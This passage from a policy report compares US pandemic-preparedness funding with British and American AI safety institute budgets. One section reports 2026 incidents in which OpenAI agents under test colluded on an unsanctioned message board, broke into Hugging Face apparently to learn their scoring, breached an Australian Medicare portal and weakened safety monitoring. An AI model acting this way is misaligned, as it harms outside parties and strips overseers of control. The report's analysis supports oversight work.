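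The reserve protected BioShield from yearly budget fights, but from 2009 Congress drew on its large unspent balance to pay for BARDA's research and other work. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service included whether to continue "diverting" the money among the open questions it put to members.

When the ten years ended, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). That is $560 million a year, the same as the yearly average of the original reserve. But Congress appropriated only $255 million for 2014 and about $2.2 billion over the five years.

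### Bird flu and the year after

The H5N1 bird flu virus emerged in Asia in 1997 and killed six people. In February 2003 the administration asked for $100 million for vaccine production in fiscal 2004, and Congress provided half. In October 2004, while the virus was spreading through Asia, a factory that supplied half the country's injectable flu vaccine failed, causing a national shortage. Congress then provided the full $100 million the administration wanted for 2005.

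The big request came a year later, after the virus had reached Europe and Hurricane Katrina had made Americans doubt their government's readiness for disasters. On 1 November 2005 the Office of Management and Budget (2005) sent Bush a request for $7.1 billion, including $251 million to detect and contain outbreaks. The virus had not infected anyone in the United States. Congress put the first $3.8 billion in the same law as money for hurricane damage, and added $2.3 billion in June 2006. Bush had threatened to veto the June bill if it cost more than $92.2 billion, but he didn't count the flu money towards that limit, according to *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

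The next table shows the health department's money for pandemic flu, in millions of dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007).

| Fiscal year | Regular appropriations | Supplemental appropriations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2005 | 99 | 83 | 182 |
| 2006 | 63 | 5,620 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2008 (request) | 1,192 | 0 | 1,192 |

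The total grew more than a hundredfold from 2004 to 2006, passing the working test for a large reallocation by a much wider margin than in any other case here. It then fell by 98 per cent. Homeland security, by contrast, had kept its gains because Congress moved them into the regular budget.

The fall was smaller than it looks, because the administration had asked for the health department's money in three yearly portions and Congress provided the first two in full within fiscal 2006. Spread over the three years of the request, the $5.7 billion comes to about $1.9 billion a year. Much of it was for factories and stockpiles, which don't need to be rebuilt every year.

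Either the administration or Congress kept seeking hundreds of millions of dollars for pandemic flu, but the money got caught in disputes about other things. For 2007 the administration requested $352 million in regular funding on top of the supplement, but Congress funded most of the government with a full-year stopgap that included only $100 million for pandemic flu and other new infections. In the spring of 2007 Congress passed a war funding bill with another $625 million for pandemic flu. Bush vetoed it over Iraq, and negotiators removed the flu money from the version he signed. The administration had objected to calling it emergency spending because it had put flu in its regular request for 2008. In November Bush vetoed the whole health spending bill, which contained $764 million for the department's pandemic flu fund.

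### Swine flu, Ebola and Zika

A new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in North America in April 2009. Because of the bird flu money, the government already had contracts with vaccine manufacturers and could place orders quickly. Congress provided $7.7 billion in June, about five times the first request, though $5.8 billion of it depended on the President telling Congress that he needed it. The vaccine came late anyway, because most manufacturers still grew the virus in chicken eggs. The first doses arrived in October, when the autumn wave peaked.

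In 2014 a traveller from Liberia died of Ebola in Dallas, and two of his nurses caught it. President Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion on 5 November, and six weeks later Congress included $5.4 billion in the year's main spending bill. Part of the money went to training and equipping American hospitals to treat dangerous infections. The resulting hospital network is still running. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes a $3 million increase for the system that includes the network's training centre and 13 regional treatment centres.

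Zika should have been at least as easy to fund as Ebola, but Congress took about seven months. The virus was causing severe birth defects, mosquitoes that could carry it lived across the American South, and Obama asked for less than a third of what he had wanted for Ebola. He sent the request in February 2016. In April, with nothing passed, his officials moved $589 million from other accounts, most of it left over from Ebola. Republicans and Democrats then fought over a bill that would have kept some of the money from a Planned Parenthood affiliate in Puerto Rico, and Congress left for its summer recess. Mosquitoes began spreading the virus in Florida in July. Congress provided $1.1 billion on 29 September in a stopgap spending law.

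The delay is a good example of institutional friction, and it shows how much an emergency request can depend on whether it happens to touch a political dispute. Zika spreads by sex as well as by mosquitoes, so the response included contraception, and opponents and supporters of Planned Parenthood fought over the bill. They had no similar reason to fight over Ebola funding. The Ebola money that officials moved was also supposed to help prevent the next Ebola outbreak, so the delay took money from that older programme.

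### Operation Warp Speed

Covid-19 brought by far the largest sums. The Trump administration first asked for $2.5 billion, half of it new money, on 24 February 2020. Congress provided $8.3 billion on 6 March and passed a relief law of about $2 trillion three weeks later.

Operation Warp Speed, which the administration announced on 15 May, was a joint effort by the health department and the Pentagon to produce 300 million doses of vaccine by January 2021. It had no appropriation of its own, so officials funded it with money Congress had already approved for the pandemic response, mostly in the Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund, the account that had held the bird flu money. The relief law required at least $3.5 billion of that account to go to BARDA and gave the health secretary wide discretion over the rest. The operation's budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion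 by the autumn. To cover the growth, officials took about $10 billion from money Congress had provided to help hospitals.

BARDA supplied most of the money and the vaccine expertise, while the Army's contracting offices handled many of the largest deals. They relied heavily on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules and so quicker to negotiate. Officials placed some of these through an existing consortium of defence suppliers, so they did not have to run a new competition. The agreements received less public scrutiny, and some gave the government weaker rights over the resulting inventions. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, let the government give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies such as filters and the giant plastic bags used to grow cells.

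A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most experimental vaccines fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a line costs $500 million, the vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, and a working vaccine will earn $1.2 billion before the cost of the line. Building early has an expected return of 0.3 × $1,200 million − $500 million, a loss of $140 million, so the company waits, and the public gets the vaccine several months later. If the government pays $300 million towards the line, building early has an expected gain of $160 million.

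The government can afford this bet when the company can't, because a few months of a pandemic cost the country far more than an unused factory. It can also bet on several vaccines at once. If six candidates each have an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. Operation Warp Speed supported six, two from each of three technologies. Their results were not really independent, since all six targeted the same protein on the virus, but using three technologies reduced the danger that one mistake would make them all fail.

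Moderna and Pfizer took different deals. BARDA paid Moderna about $955 million for development and then $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but agreed in July 2020 to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only after regulators had authorised the vaccine. Pfizer still bore the risk that its vaccine would fail, but not the risk that a successful vaccine would have no buyer. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had ended before anyone could sell a vaccine for it. BioShield had offered companies only a promise to buy, and VaxGen had been too small to survive on that.

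Regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. The operation fell far short of its target of 300 million doses by January, but nobody had ever developed a vaccine for a new disease nearly so fast.

The speed depended on work that was years old. In 2013 DARPA, the military research agency founded after Sputnik, had awarded Moderna up to $25 million for research on vaccines and treatments made from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. BARDA had backed the company's Zika vaccine in 2016, and government scientists had already used a related coronavirus to work out how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, counted at least $31.9 billion of federal money up to March 2022, of which only $337 million, about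 1 per cent, came before the pandemic. The Zika vaccine never reached the market, so an auditor in 2019 could have called the spending a waste.

Standing capacity did not always work. Since 2012 the government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in an emergency, but it had not made sure that the factory could do so. In 2021 workers there contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and production stopped for months.

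### What Covid-19 left in the regular budget

In September 2021, after more than 600,000 Americans had died of Covid-19, the Biden administration published a $65.3 billion plan to transform the country's defences against pandemics over seven to ten years. More than a third of the money would have gone to vaccines, and the President's science adviser compared the plan to the Apollo programme. The plan did not pass, which suggests that the size of a shock does not by itself determine how much a government spends on preventing the next one.

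Congress provided none of the packages the administration sought for pandemic preparedness and the Covid-19 response. The administration hoped to start with at least $15 billion from the large social spending bill then before Congress, but the bill shrank and then died in the Senate. In March 2022 House leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the Covid-19 response from another bill. The administration then requested $81.7 billion for preparedness work at the health department (HHS), as mandatory money, which a law provides without a new vote each year. When that failed too, HHS reduced the request to $20 billion over five years for fiscal 2024. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* repeated the $20 billion request for 2025.

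Meanwhile, the ordinary yearly budgets were growing. The table shows BARDA's research budget and BioShield's budget in millions of dollars. The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from the Alliance for Biosecurity (2024) and the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), a coalition that lobbies for these programmes. The 2026 figures are rounded and come from the Senate Appropriations Committee. The last row shows the amounts in the House bill for 2027, which is now before the U.S. Congress.

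| Fiscal year | BARDA research | BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 415 | 255 |
| 2019 | 562 | 735 |
| 2023 | 950 | 820 |
| 2025 | 1,015 | 825 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 850 |
| 2027 (House bill) | 1,060 | 880 |

BARDA's research budget grew by about 80 per cent between 2019 and 2026, or perhaps 40 per cent after inflation. Its fastest rise was 59 per cent in two years, from $597 million in 2021 to $950 million in 2023. The deadliest pandemic in a century produced an enormous burst of emergency spending, but the increase in BARDA's regular budget fell far short of a tripling and so fails the working test.

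BioShield's budget nearly tripled between 2014 and 2019, when there was no bioterrorist attack, then grew by only 16 per cent over seven years that included Covid-19. The first rise probably happened because the old reserve fund had run out and BARDA had products ready to buy. Congress had paid to develop these products but could not stockpile them without providing more money.

Manufacturing capacity for medical supplies kept much less of its emergency funding. According to ASPR's budget justification, its industrial base office supported $17 billion of investment in domestic manufacturing during the pandemic. The relevant line in the regular budget was zero in fiscal 2023, and the agency asked for $95 million for 2025. The House committee now proposes to add $65 million to the office's budget. Building the factories was presumably in part a one-off cost, but one reason to fund domestic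 factories is to keep them open when demand is low, which costs money every year.

### The mRNA cancellations

On 5 August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the vaccines failed to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. In May his department had cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mostly for a bird flu vaccine.

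The Covid-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, although Kennedy was right that they did not reliably prevent infection, especially as the virus mutated. They were also quick to develop, because manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine within days of learning a new virus's genetic sequence. Earlier in 2025 the department had committed $500 million to vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, a much older method. That method may one day produce a broader flu vaccine, but growing and inactivating a virus takes longer, and slow vaccine production was the problem in the 2009 flu pandemic.

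Congress did not vote on any of this. It appropriates BARDA's research money as a lump sum, and the department chooses the projects. BARDA's total stayed at about $1 billion for 2026, and the House bill would raise it. So a budget line can survive in full while the officials who control it abandon the work it was best known for. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the policy image of mRNA vaccines changed among the people who had just taken charge of the venue. They needed no new law to abandon the work, and the programme's stable base funding did not protect its scientists.

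### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe this history as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. This is now the standard explanation for why countries are repeatedly unprepared. A working group set up by the World Bank used the phrase in the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*.

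There is strong evidence that emergency money does not last when later funding is compared with the peak. Flu money fell by 98 per cent in a year, officials diverted part of the Ebola fund to fight Zika, and the 2021 plan came to nothing while people were still dying of Covid-19.

Funding is still well above its level before each shock, however, so "neglect" is a poor word for what followed. The pandemic flu line was $50 million in 2004 and is $313 million in the House bill for 2027, which is several times as much even after inflation. The bill also includes the permission Congress gave in 2006 to build and renovate privately owned vaccine factories. BARDA did not exist before bird flu. For 2026 the President proposed cutting the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of emergency drugs and supplies, from $980 million to $750 million, but Congress, led by his own party, gave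 it about $1 billion.

A third comparison is with what the work would cost to do properly. Most programmes have no published estimate of this, but the law requires the health agencies to estimate every year what they would need over five years to be ready for biological, chemical and nuclear emergencies. The latest estimate, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), is $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. If budgets stayed at the level the President proposed for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short. BARDA alone would need $13.7 billion in 2027, but the closest matching lines in the House bill add up to about $2.3 billion.

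Officials measured this unmet need before any jump in funding, so it helps test the theory that pressure builds until institutions give way. An earlier edition put BARDA's shortfall at $29.5 billion through 2027, according to ASPR, and no jump followed, which counts against the theory in its simple form. But the estimate comes from the agencies that would receive the money, and it deliberately ignores competing priorities, so a sceptical appropriator can easily discount it. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also objected that the document lacks a coherent plan of action, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The document appeared in July 2026, not long after a hantavirus outbreak and during an Ebola epidemic in Africa.

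### Why some budgets held

The budget lines that kept their money differed in several ways from those that lost it, but there are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most.

The programmes that lasted have their own line in the regular spending bill. BARDA's line gave it a base for later budgets. The Zika money and most of the Covid-19 money came through emergency laws and had no regular line, so supporters who wanted to continue the work had to secure the full amount again. A programme can move from emergency to regular funding, as the hospital network built for Ebola did. Its emergency money lasted about five years, which gave hospitals time to hire staff and Congress a deadline for deciding whether to keep funding it.

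They also buy things that wear out. Drugs in the stockpile expire, and a government that lets them expire visibly wastes the money it spent. ASPR reports that two products have recently moved from BioShield to the stockpile's own budget and that up to eleven more could follow by 2029, each with storage and replacement costs. Vaccine bought for a single outbreak creates no obligation to keep restocking. Most of the Covid-19 spending went on doses, and ending it in 2023, when vaccination moved to ordinary pharmacies and insurers, was more like finishing a job than neglecting one.

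A link to national security also helps win support. The House committee's summary lists the $105 million increase for these medical products under health, national security and border protection, in a bill that cuts the health department's overall budget by 4 per cent. Anthrax and smallpox are still among the threats that justify BioShield, which has made it easier for legislators who dislike health spending to support BioShield. The 2021 plan covered some of the same science, but it was part of a Democratic president's programme and came when vaccines had become one of the most partisan subjects in the country.

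Finally, the programs that survived have the support of companies whose only likely buyer is the government. The Alliance for Biosecurity speaks for these companies through Jack Kingston, a former congressman who once chaired the House subcommittee that writes the health bill. Its members have good reason to lobby every year, even when few people are thinking about epidemics, much as earthquake experts kept their subject in the news between earthquakes. People whom the 2021 plan might have saved don't know who they are, so they can't form a coalition. The lobby's influence is limited, though. The Alliance asked for $1.4 billion for BARDA's research in both 2025 and 2026 and is asking for the same amount for 2027, but Congress has stayed close to $1 billion.

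## How AI safety budgets moved from 2023 to 2026, and why Britain and America differed

In July 2026 Britain and the United States faced the same alarming incident, in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Three months later the British government promised an extra £120 million to its testing institute, AISI, while the American centre, CAISI, still had a budget of $10 million a year. The two budgets had moved apart long before July, so this is not a clean comparison of two responses to one shock.

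### The sums, and what kind of sums they are

Headline figures for the two institutes are hard to compare because some are yearly, some cover several years, and several of the American ones are not amounts of money.

| When | Institute | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AISI's forerunner | £100 million | Start-up total |
| Fiscal 2024 | CAISI | Up to $10 million | Cap |
| Fiscal 2025 | CAISI | No new sum | Full-year stopgap |
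| June 2025 | AISI | £240 million | Multi-year total |
| Fiscal 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million | Cap |
| Fiscal 2027 | CAISI | $28.0 million | President's request |
| Fiscal 2027–32 | CAISI | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a committee's bill |
| June 2026 | CAISI | $100 million a year | Authorisation in a withdrawn amendment |
| October 2026 | AISI | £120 million extra | Announced total, no number of years |

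Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, pledged the £240 million to AISI in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the pledge averages £80 million a year if AISI spends it on day-to-day costs, or £60 million if it spends it on investment. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million at the exchange rate of October 2026, which fits the four-year reading better. But "about one-eighth" is imprecise, and the actual annual budget could be somewhat higher.

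The American economy is seven or eight times as large as the British one, so relative to the size of its economy, Britain was spending around sixty times as much on its institute as the United States was on its own.

Of the American figures in the table, only the caps describe money that CAISI could spend. The wording "up to $10 million" allows NIST, the centre's parent agency, to give it less. The President's request for 2027 starts from a base of $11.0 million, presumably because NIST counts slightly differently from Congress.

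### Britain's money came before any disaster

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and that November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). ChatGPT had amazed people when it came out five months before the announcement, and well-known researchers had begun to warn publicly about where the technology was heading, but no AI system had caused a disaster.

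This fits poorly with the view that shocks raise budgets, unless the release of an impressive product counts as a shock. It might under Kingdon's loose use of "focusing event", but Birkland's definition requires harm or the revelation of possible harm. The framing view fits better. A prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on AI safety took up the subject himself, and he could fund it without new legislation.

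The taskforce may also be the only large reallocation either country has made so far. As a new programme, it needed only to reach $100 million a year to qualify. Its £100 million in start-up money was worth about $125 million at the time, so it would have qualified if it had spent the money within a year. AISI's later budget of £60 million to £80 million suggests that spending was slower, and at £50 million a year the taskforce would have fallen short.

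Americans saw the same product launch and warnings as the British. The Biden administration responded with voluntary agreements under which leading companies shared details of their models with the new institute, and it got much the same publicity as Sunak's government for far less money.

### America before July 2026

Every American step in the table came before the break-in. Congress passed the 2026 cap in January, and the President's request for 2027 and the House Science Committee's bill followed in the first half of the year.

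By the committee's debate on 25 June, two Republicans with power over the bill already wanted a larger sum, but they put it off to protect the bill. Roll Call reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the $20 million a year in the bill should go up. He wanted to authorise CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Besides his $100 million amendment, Jay Obernolte offered and withdrew one to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

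Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would write CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could win the centre support from companies that dislike state rules. But plenty of governors and state attorneys general would fight a law that overrode their own, and that fight could hold up the centre even though the centre itself is uncontroversial, as disputes over other provisions held up the Zika money in 2016.

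CAISI lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the centre alongside his own job ever since.

### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the testing, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

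OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By 16 October the company had published 19 more cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. On 20 October OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents during testing.

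Attribution was hardly a problem here, although it had been a major worry for people who doubted that warning shots would work. The company responsible identified its own agents as the cause, so officials did not have to wait for investigators to agree.

The harm was modest, however. Nobody died, and most people were unaffected. The news also came out gradually over three months, and some of the incidents predated the one that first made headlines. As a whole, 2026 looks more like the pattern in the flood research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which experience of the same problem accumulates until officials act, than like the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

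### What Britain paid for

Britain responded in stages. On 12 October the government announced measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly by the Cabinet Office, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. They included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke on the same theme at Imperial College London that day.

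The funding announcement followed on 24 October, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million under the heading of AI security. Only AISI's share of that counts as AI safety spending.

| Item | Sum | AI safety spending? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | No, it will use AI to detect biological threats |
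| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | No |
| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million | No, it will use AI to find flaws in other systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | No, it will use AI agents for cyber defence |

The other £295 million, or 71 per cent, went to biosecurity and cyber defence. Some of that could well reduce the damage from an AI system that misbehaves or is misused, but £230 million of the £295 million mostly pays for using AI.

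On Budget day the Chancellor, John Healey, added a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). This is the part of the package most obviously shaped by the events of the summer. The unit does count as AI safety spending and brings that spending to £160 million, about 35 per cent of an enlarged security total of £455 million.

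Industry was also a large part of the package. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists another £206 million, including £60 million to invest in British companies, £60 million for research and procurement contracts, and £18 million for a chip design academy. Reuters also reports that Anthropic, one of the companies AISI tests, had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year. AISI's extra money, however many years it has to last, equals a little over 1 per cent of that.

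OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million the government is putting in. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. None of them are for AISI, but the offer means the government will depend on these companies for one part of its AI security work while it tests their products in another.

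### Did the incidents cause the package?

Britain's ministers had several reasons to act that October, and it's difficult to separate them.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it says were "piling pressure on governments". The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) instead points to PHP2Shell, a set of newly discovered software flaws that had forced government websites across Europe offline in the week before the announcement. Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that "we need to padlock our systems".

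The flaws probably affected how ministers presented the package more than what was in it. The government had already announced its 12 October measures, and departments rarely design a new national centre in a week.

A third explanation is political. This was Healey's first Budget, under a fairly new prime minister, and a new Chancellor wants things to announce. Koopman quotes Healey telling MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", which suggests he would have wanted an AI package in any year.

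How the money was divided is better evidence than the timing. The biggest single item was a biosecurity programme, although none of the summer's best-known incidents involved biology. If ministers had only been trying to prevent another Hugging Face incident, most of the money would have gone to AISI and the agentic unit. The division fits the framing view, in which a broad perception of AI as a security threat draws in every office that can claim a security role. The shock view can explain the £40 million unit and part of AISI's £120 million, but little of the rest.

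Accumulated pressure is harder to assess. AISI had received substantial sums since 2023, so it was not obviously neglected. But there is no measure of how many models it had been leaving untested, so nobody can tell whether it was short of money in July.

### Does the £120 million pass the working test?

AISI easily clears the test's floor of $100 million a year. Whether its spending triples in time depends on how many years the £120 million has to cover, which the Treasury did not specify in its announcement. It did specify a timescale for some smaller items, such as £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. The Next Web also lists £23 million "over three years" for an AI economics institute.

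Assuming a base of £60 million and an even spread, the possibilities are these:

| Years covered | New yearly budget | Multiple of the base | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180 million ($241 million) | 3.0 | Just |
| 2 | £120 million ($161 million) | 2.0 | No |
| 3 | £100 million ($134 million) | 1.7 | No |
| 4 | £90 million ($120 million) | 1.5 | No |

If the base is £80 million, even the one-year case falls short, at 2.5 times. Adding the agentic unit to AISI makes little difference unless the government also spends that money in a single year.

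A one-year reading seems unlikely, because AISI would have to triple its activity in twelve months while competing with AI companies for staff. Britain most likely gave its institute a big increase, perhaps 50% or 100%, but well short of a tripling. That is still far larger than most budget changes.

The increase also came in a hard year for the public finances. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) estimates that the conflict in the Middle East will add an average of £14 billion a year to the cost of government debt. In *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) described the Budget as "built on fiscal discipline". Baumgartner and colleagues expect an economic crisis to crowd out other subjects, but AISI's funding still rose, perhaps because £120 million is less than 1 per cent of the added debt cost. The next spending review will determine whether the increase becomes part of AISI's base budget.

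### What Washington did

Members of Congress and state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the July break-in. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, though ABC News reports that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. He also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks, and in October he set up the Super Intelligence Force.

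California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, the company could face costs far larger than CAISI's budget without any of that money going to public testing. The lawsuit fits some writers' expectation that an AI disaster would bring restrictions more readily than spending.

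CAISI's own budget did not change. In early December, Congress had still not finished the 2027 bill that covers CAISI, and the stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. The President's request for $28.0 million would be a large percentage increase, but it predates the incidents, so granting it in full would not necessarily be a response to them.

Washington spends much more on using AI than on AI safety. The tax and spending law of July 2025 provided $400 million for AI at the Department of Energy and Cyber Command, which is 40 times CAISI's yearly cap. These were one-off sums, so the yearly gap is smaller. The British package also gives more to using AI, but the difference is much smaller. Its £230 million for defensive uses of AI is slightly less than twice what AISI received.

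### Why the two governments differed

The budget calendar is the simplest explanation. Britain's Budget happened to fall three months after the break-in, when the subject was still in the news and ministers were looking for measures to include. CAISI's 2027 request was already with Congress by July, and NIST's next request would not provide money until October 2027.

The calendar explains why no new American money had arrived, but not why nobody in charge made a serious effort to get any. Congress can vote money within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The September stopgap could have included an exception for CAISI, and about $50 million would have been too small to hold up the bill. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November, so any request for an exception had failed.

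In America, the separation of powers made asking for more money less attractive. Healey and a few colleagues could settle AISI's increase themselves, while in the June debate CAISI's supporters cut their own request before any opponent had spoken. Institutional friction therefore fits the two histories quite well. Britain has changed its institute's funding three times since 2023, while the American figure has barely changed. The pressure account roughly predicts this contrast if the need for testing has been growing in both countries, but it also predicts an eventual American jump, which has not happened.

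Friction can't be the only cause, because the President can ask for money by himself. Trump's preference for self-policing also seems to matter, since a government that expects companies to check their own models has less reason to hire people to check them again. But an administration can prefer voluntary rules and still fund testers generously, because someone has to find out whether companies are keeping their promises. A few months earlier, Trump's administration had asked to multiply CAISI's funding by two and a half. Britain's testing also relies heavily on companies' cooperation, and its government still pays for a large institute.

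The standing of the two institutes probably matters more to their budgets than either government's philosophy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and advises both British ministers and allied governments, and it puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. An institute with that standing can tell a Chancellor what it would do with £120 million.

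CAISI has no permanent head to make its case, and its supporters have little recent work to point to. Even a sympathetic appropriator might wonder whether it could spend $100 million well. But the small budget may have partly caused these weaknesses. Good people leave an organisation that has little money and a new boss every few months, and their departure then becomes a reason not to fund it. Britain's early £100 million may have mattered mainly because it kept AISI out of this cycle.

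American officials would most likely cite fear of losing to China as the explanation. A public report that an American model is dangerous might slow its maker down. Britain has less to lose, because the models it tests come mostly from other countries' companies. Yet the same fear can support testing, as NIST's case for the $28.0 million and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models suggest. Fear of China helps explain which tests the American government wants and perhaps why it stopped publishing some of them. It doesn't explain a budget of $10 million well, because that sum is too small to buy much of an advantage.

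Of the five differences, the difference in standing is the best candidate for the main cause, because it goes back to 2023 and so can explain a gap that existed before the incidents. The calendar and self-policing can explain only what happened after July. But all five differences point in the same direction, and with only two countries to compare, nobody can isolate the effect of any one. There is no way to test whether a Britain with a weak institute would have done nothing in October, or whether a United States with a strong one would have added $100 million to a stopgap.

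### Canada and Australia

Canada adds a little evidence. It launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. That is even less than CAISI's budget in absolute terms, although Canada has a parliamentary system much like Britain's and a government that can pass its own budgets. Low friction in budgeting evidently doesn't produce a large institute unless someone in power wants one.

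Australia also acted before the incidents, announcing its institute in November 2025 and committing A$29.9 million to it. It could later claim more plausibly than Britain to have been harmed by one, because an OpenAI agent had got into Australian government systems. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As the title suggests, the government first considered tougher rules for the companies.

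## Which events and framings could bring a large increase

An incident can alarm a government and still leave its AI safety institute with the same budget, as CAISI's supporters found in 2026. The cases from Sputnik onwards suggest five conditions that usually accompany a large reallocation:

- visible harm or humiliation, which people outside the field notice
- a leader, such as a president or a senior legislator, who takes up the cause
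- an agency able to own the work, with the authority and staff to spend the money
- a remedy that money can buy, such as vaccines or airport screeners
- a budget vehicle within reach, meaning a bill or Budget that can carry the money within months

The table marks each condition as present, absent or disputed. The marks are judgements made by someone who already knew how each case ended. "Briefly" means that emergency money met the working test and then mostly stopped.

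| Case | Harm or humiliation | Leader | Agency | Remedy | Vehicle | Large reallocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding after Sputnik, 1957–59 | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| Fallout shelters, 1957–58 | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present | No |
| Apollo, 1961–63 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| Homeland security, 2001–03 | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | In some programmes |
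| Project BioShield, 2003–04 | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2005–06 | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Briefly |
| Swine flu, 2009, and Ebola, 2014 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Briefly |
| Zika, 2016 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Briefly |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Briefly |
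| Pandemic plan, 2021–23 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | No |
| British AI taskforce, 2023 | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed |
| American AI after DeepSeek, 2025 | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| AISI, 2026 | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Probably not |
| CAISI, 2026 | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Present | No |

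Some of the disputed marks could easily be reversed. Eisenhower played down Sputnik while Lyndon Johnson pressed for action. Bird flu had infected nobody in the United States, but Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed Bush's government. Congress had a bill that could have included the start of Biden's pandemic plan, but it didn't pass.

Leadership looks like the most important condition, because neither case without a leader succeeded. But politicians prefer causes they expect to win, so a cause may attract a leader because it was already likely to get money. The vehicle condition is similarly circular, since any bill that passes looks like a good vehicle afterwards. Having an agency beforehand seems to matter least, because governments often create one with the new money.

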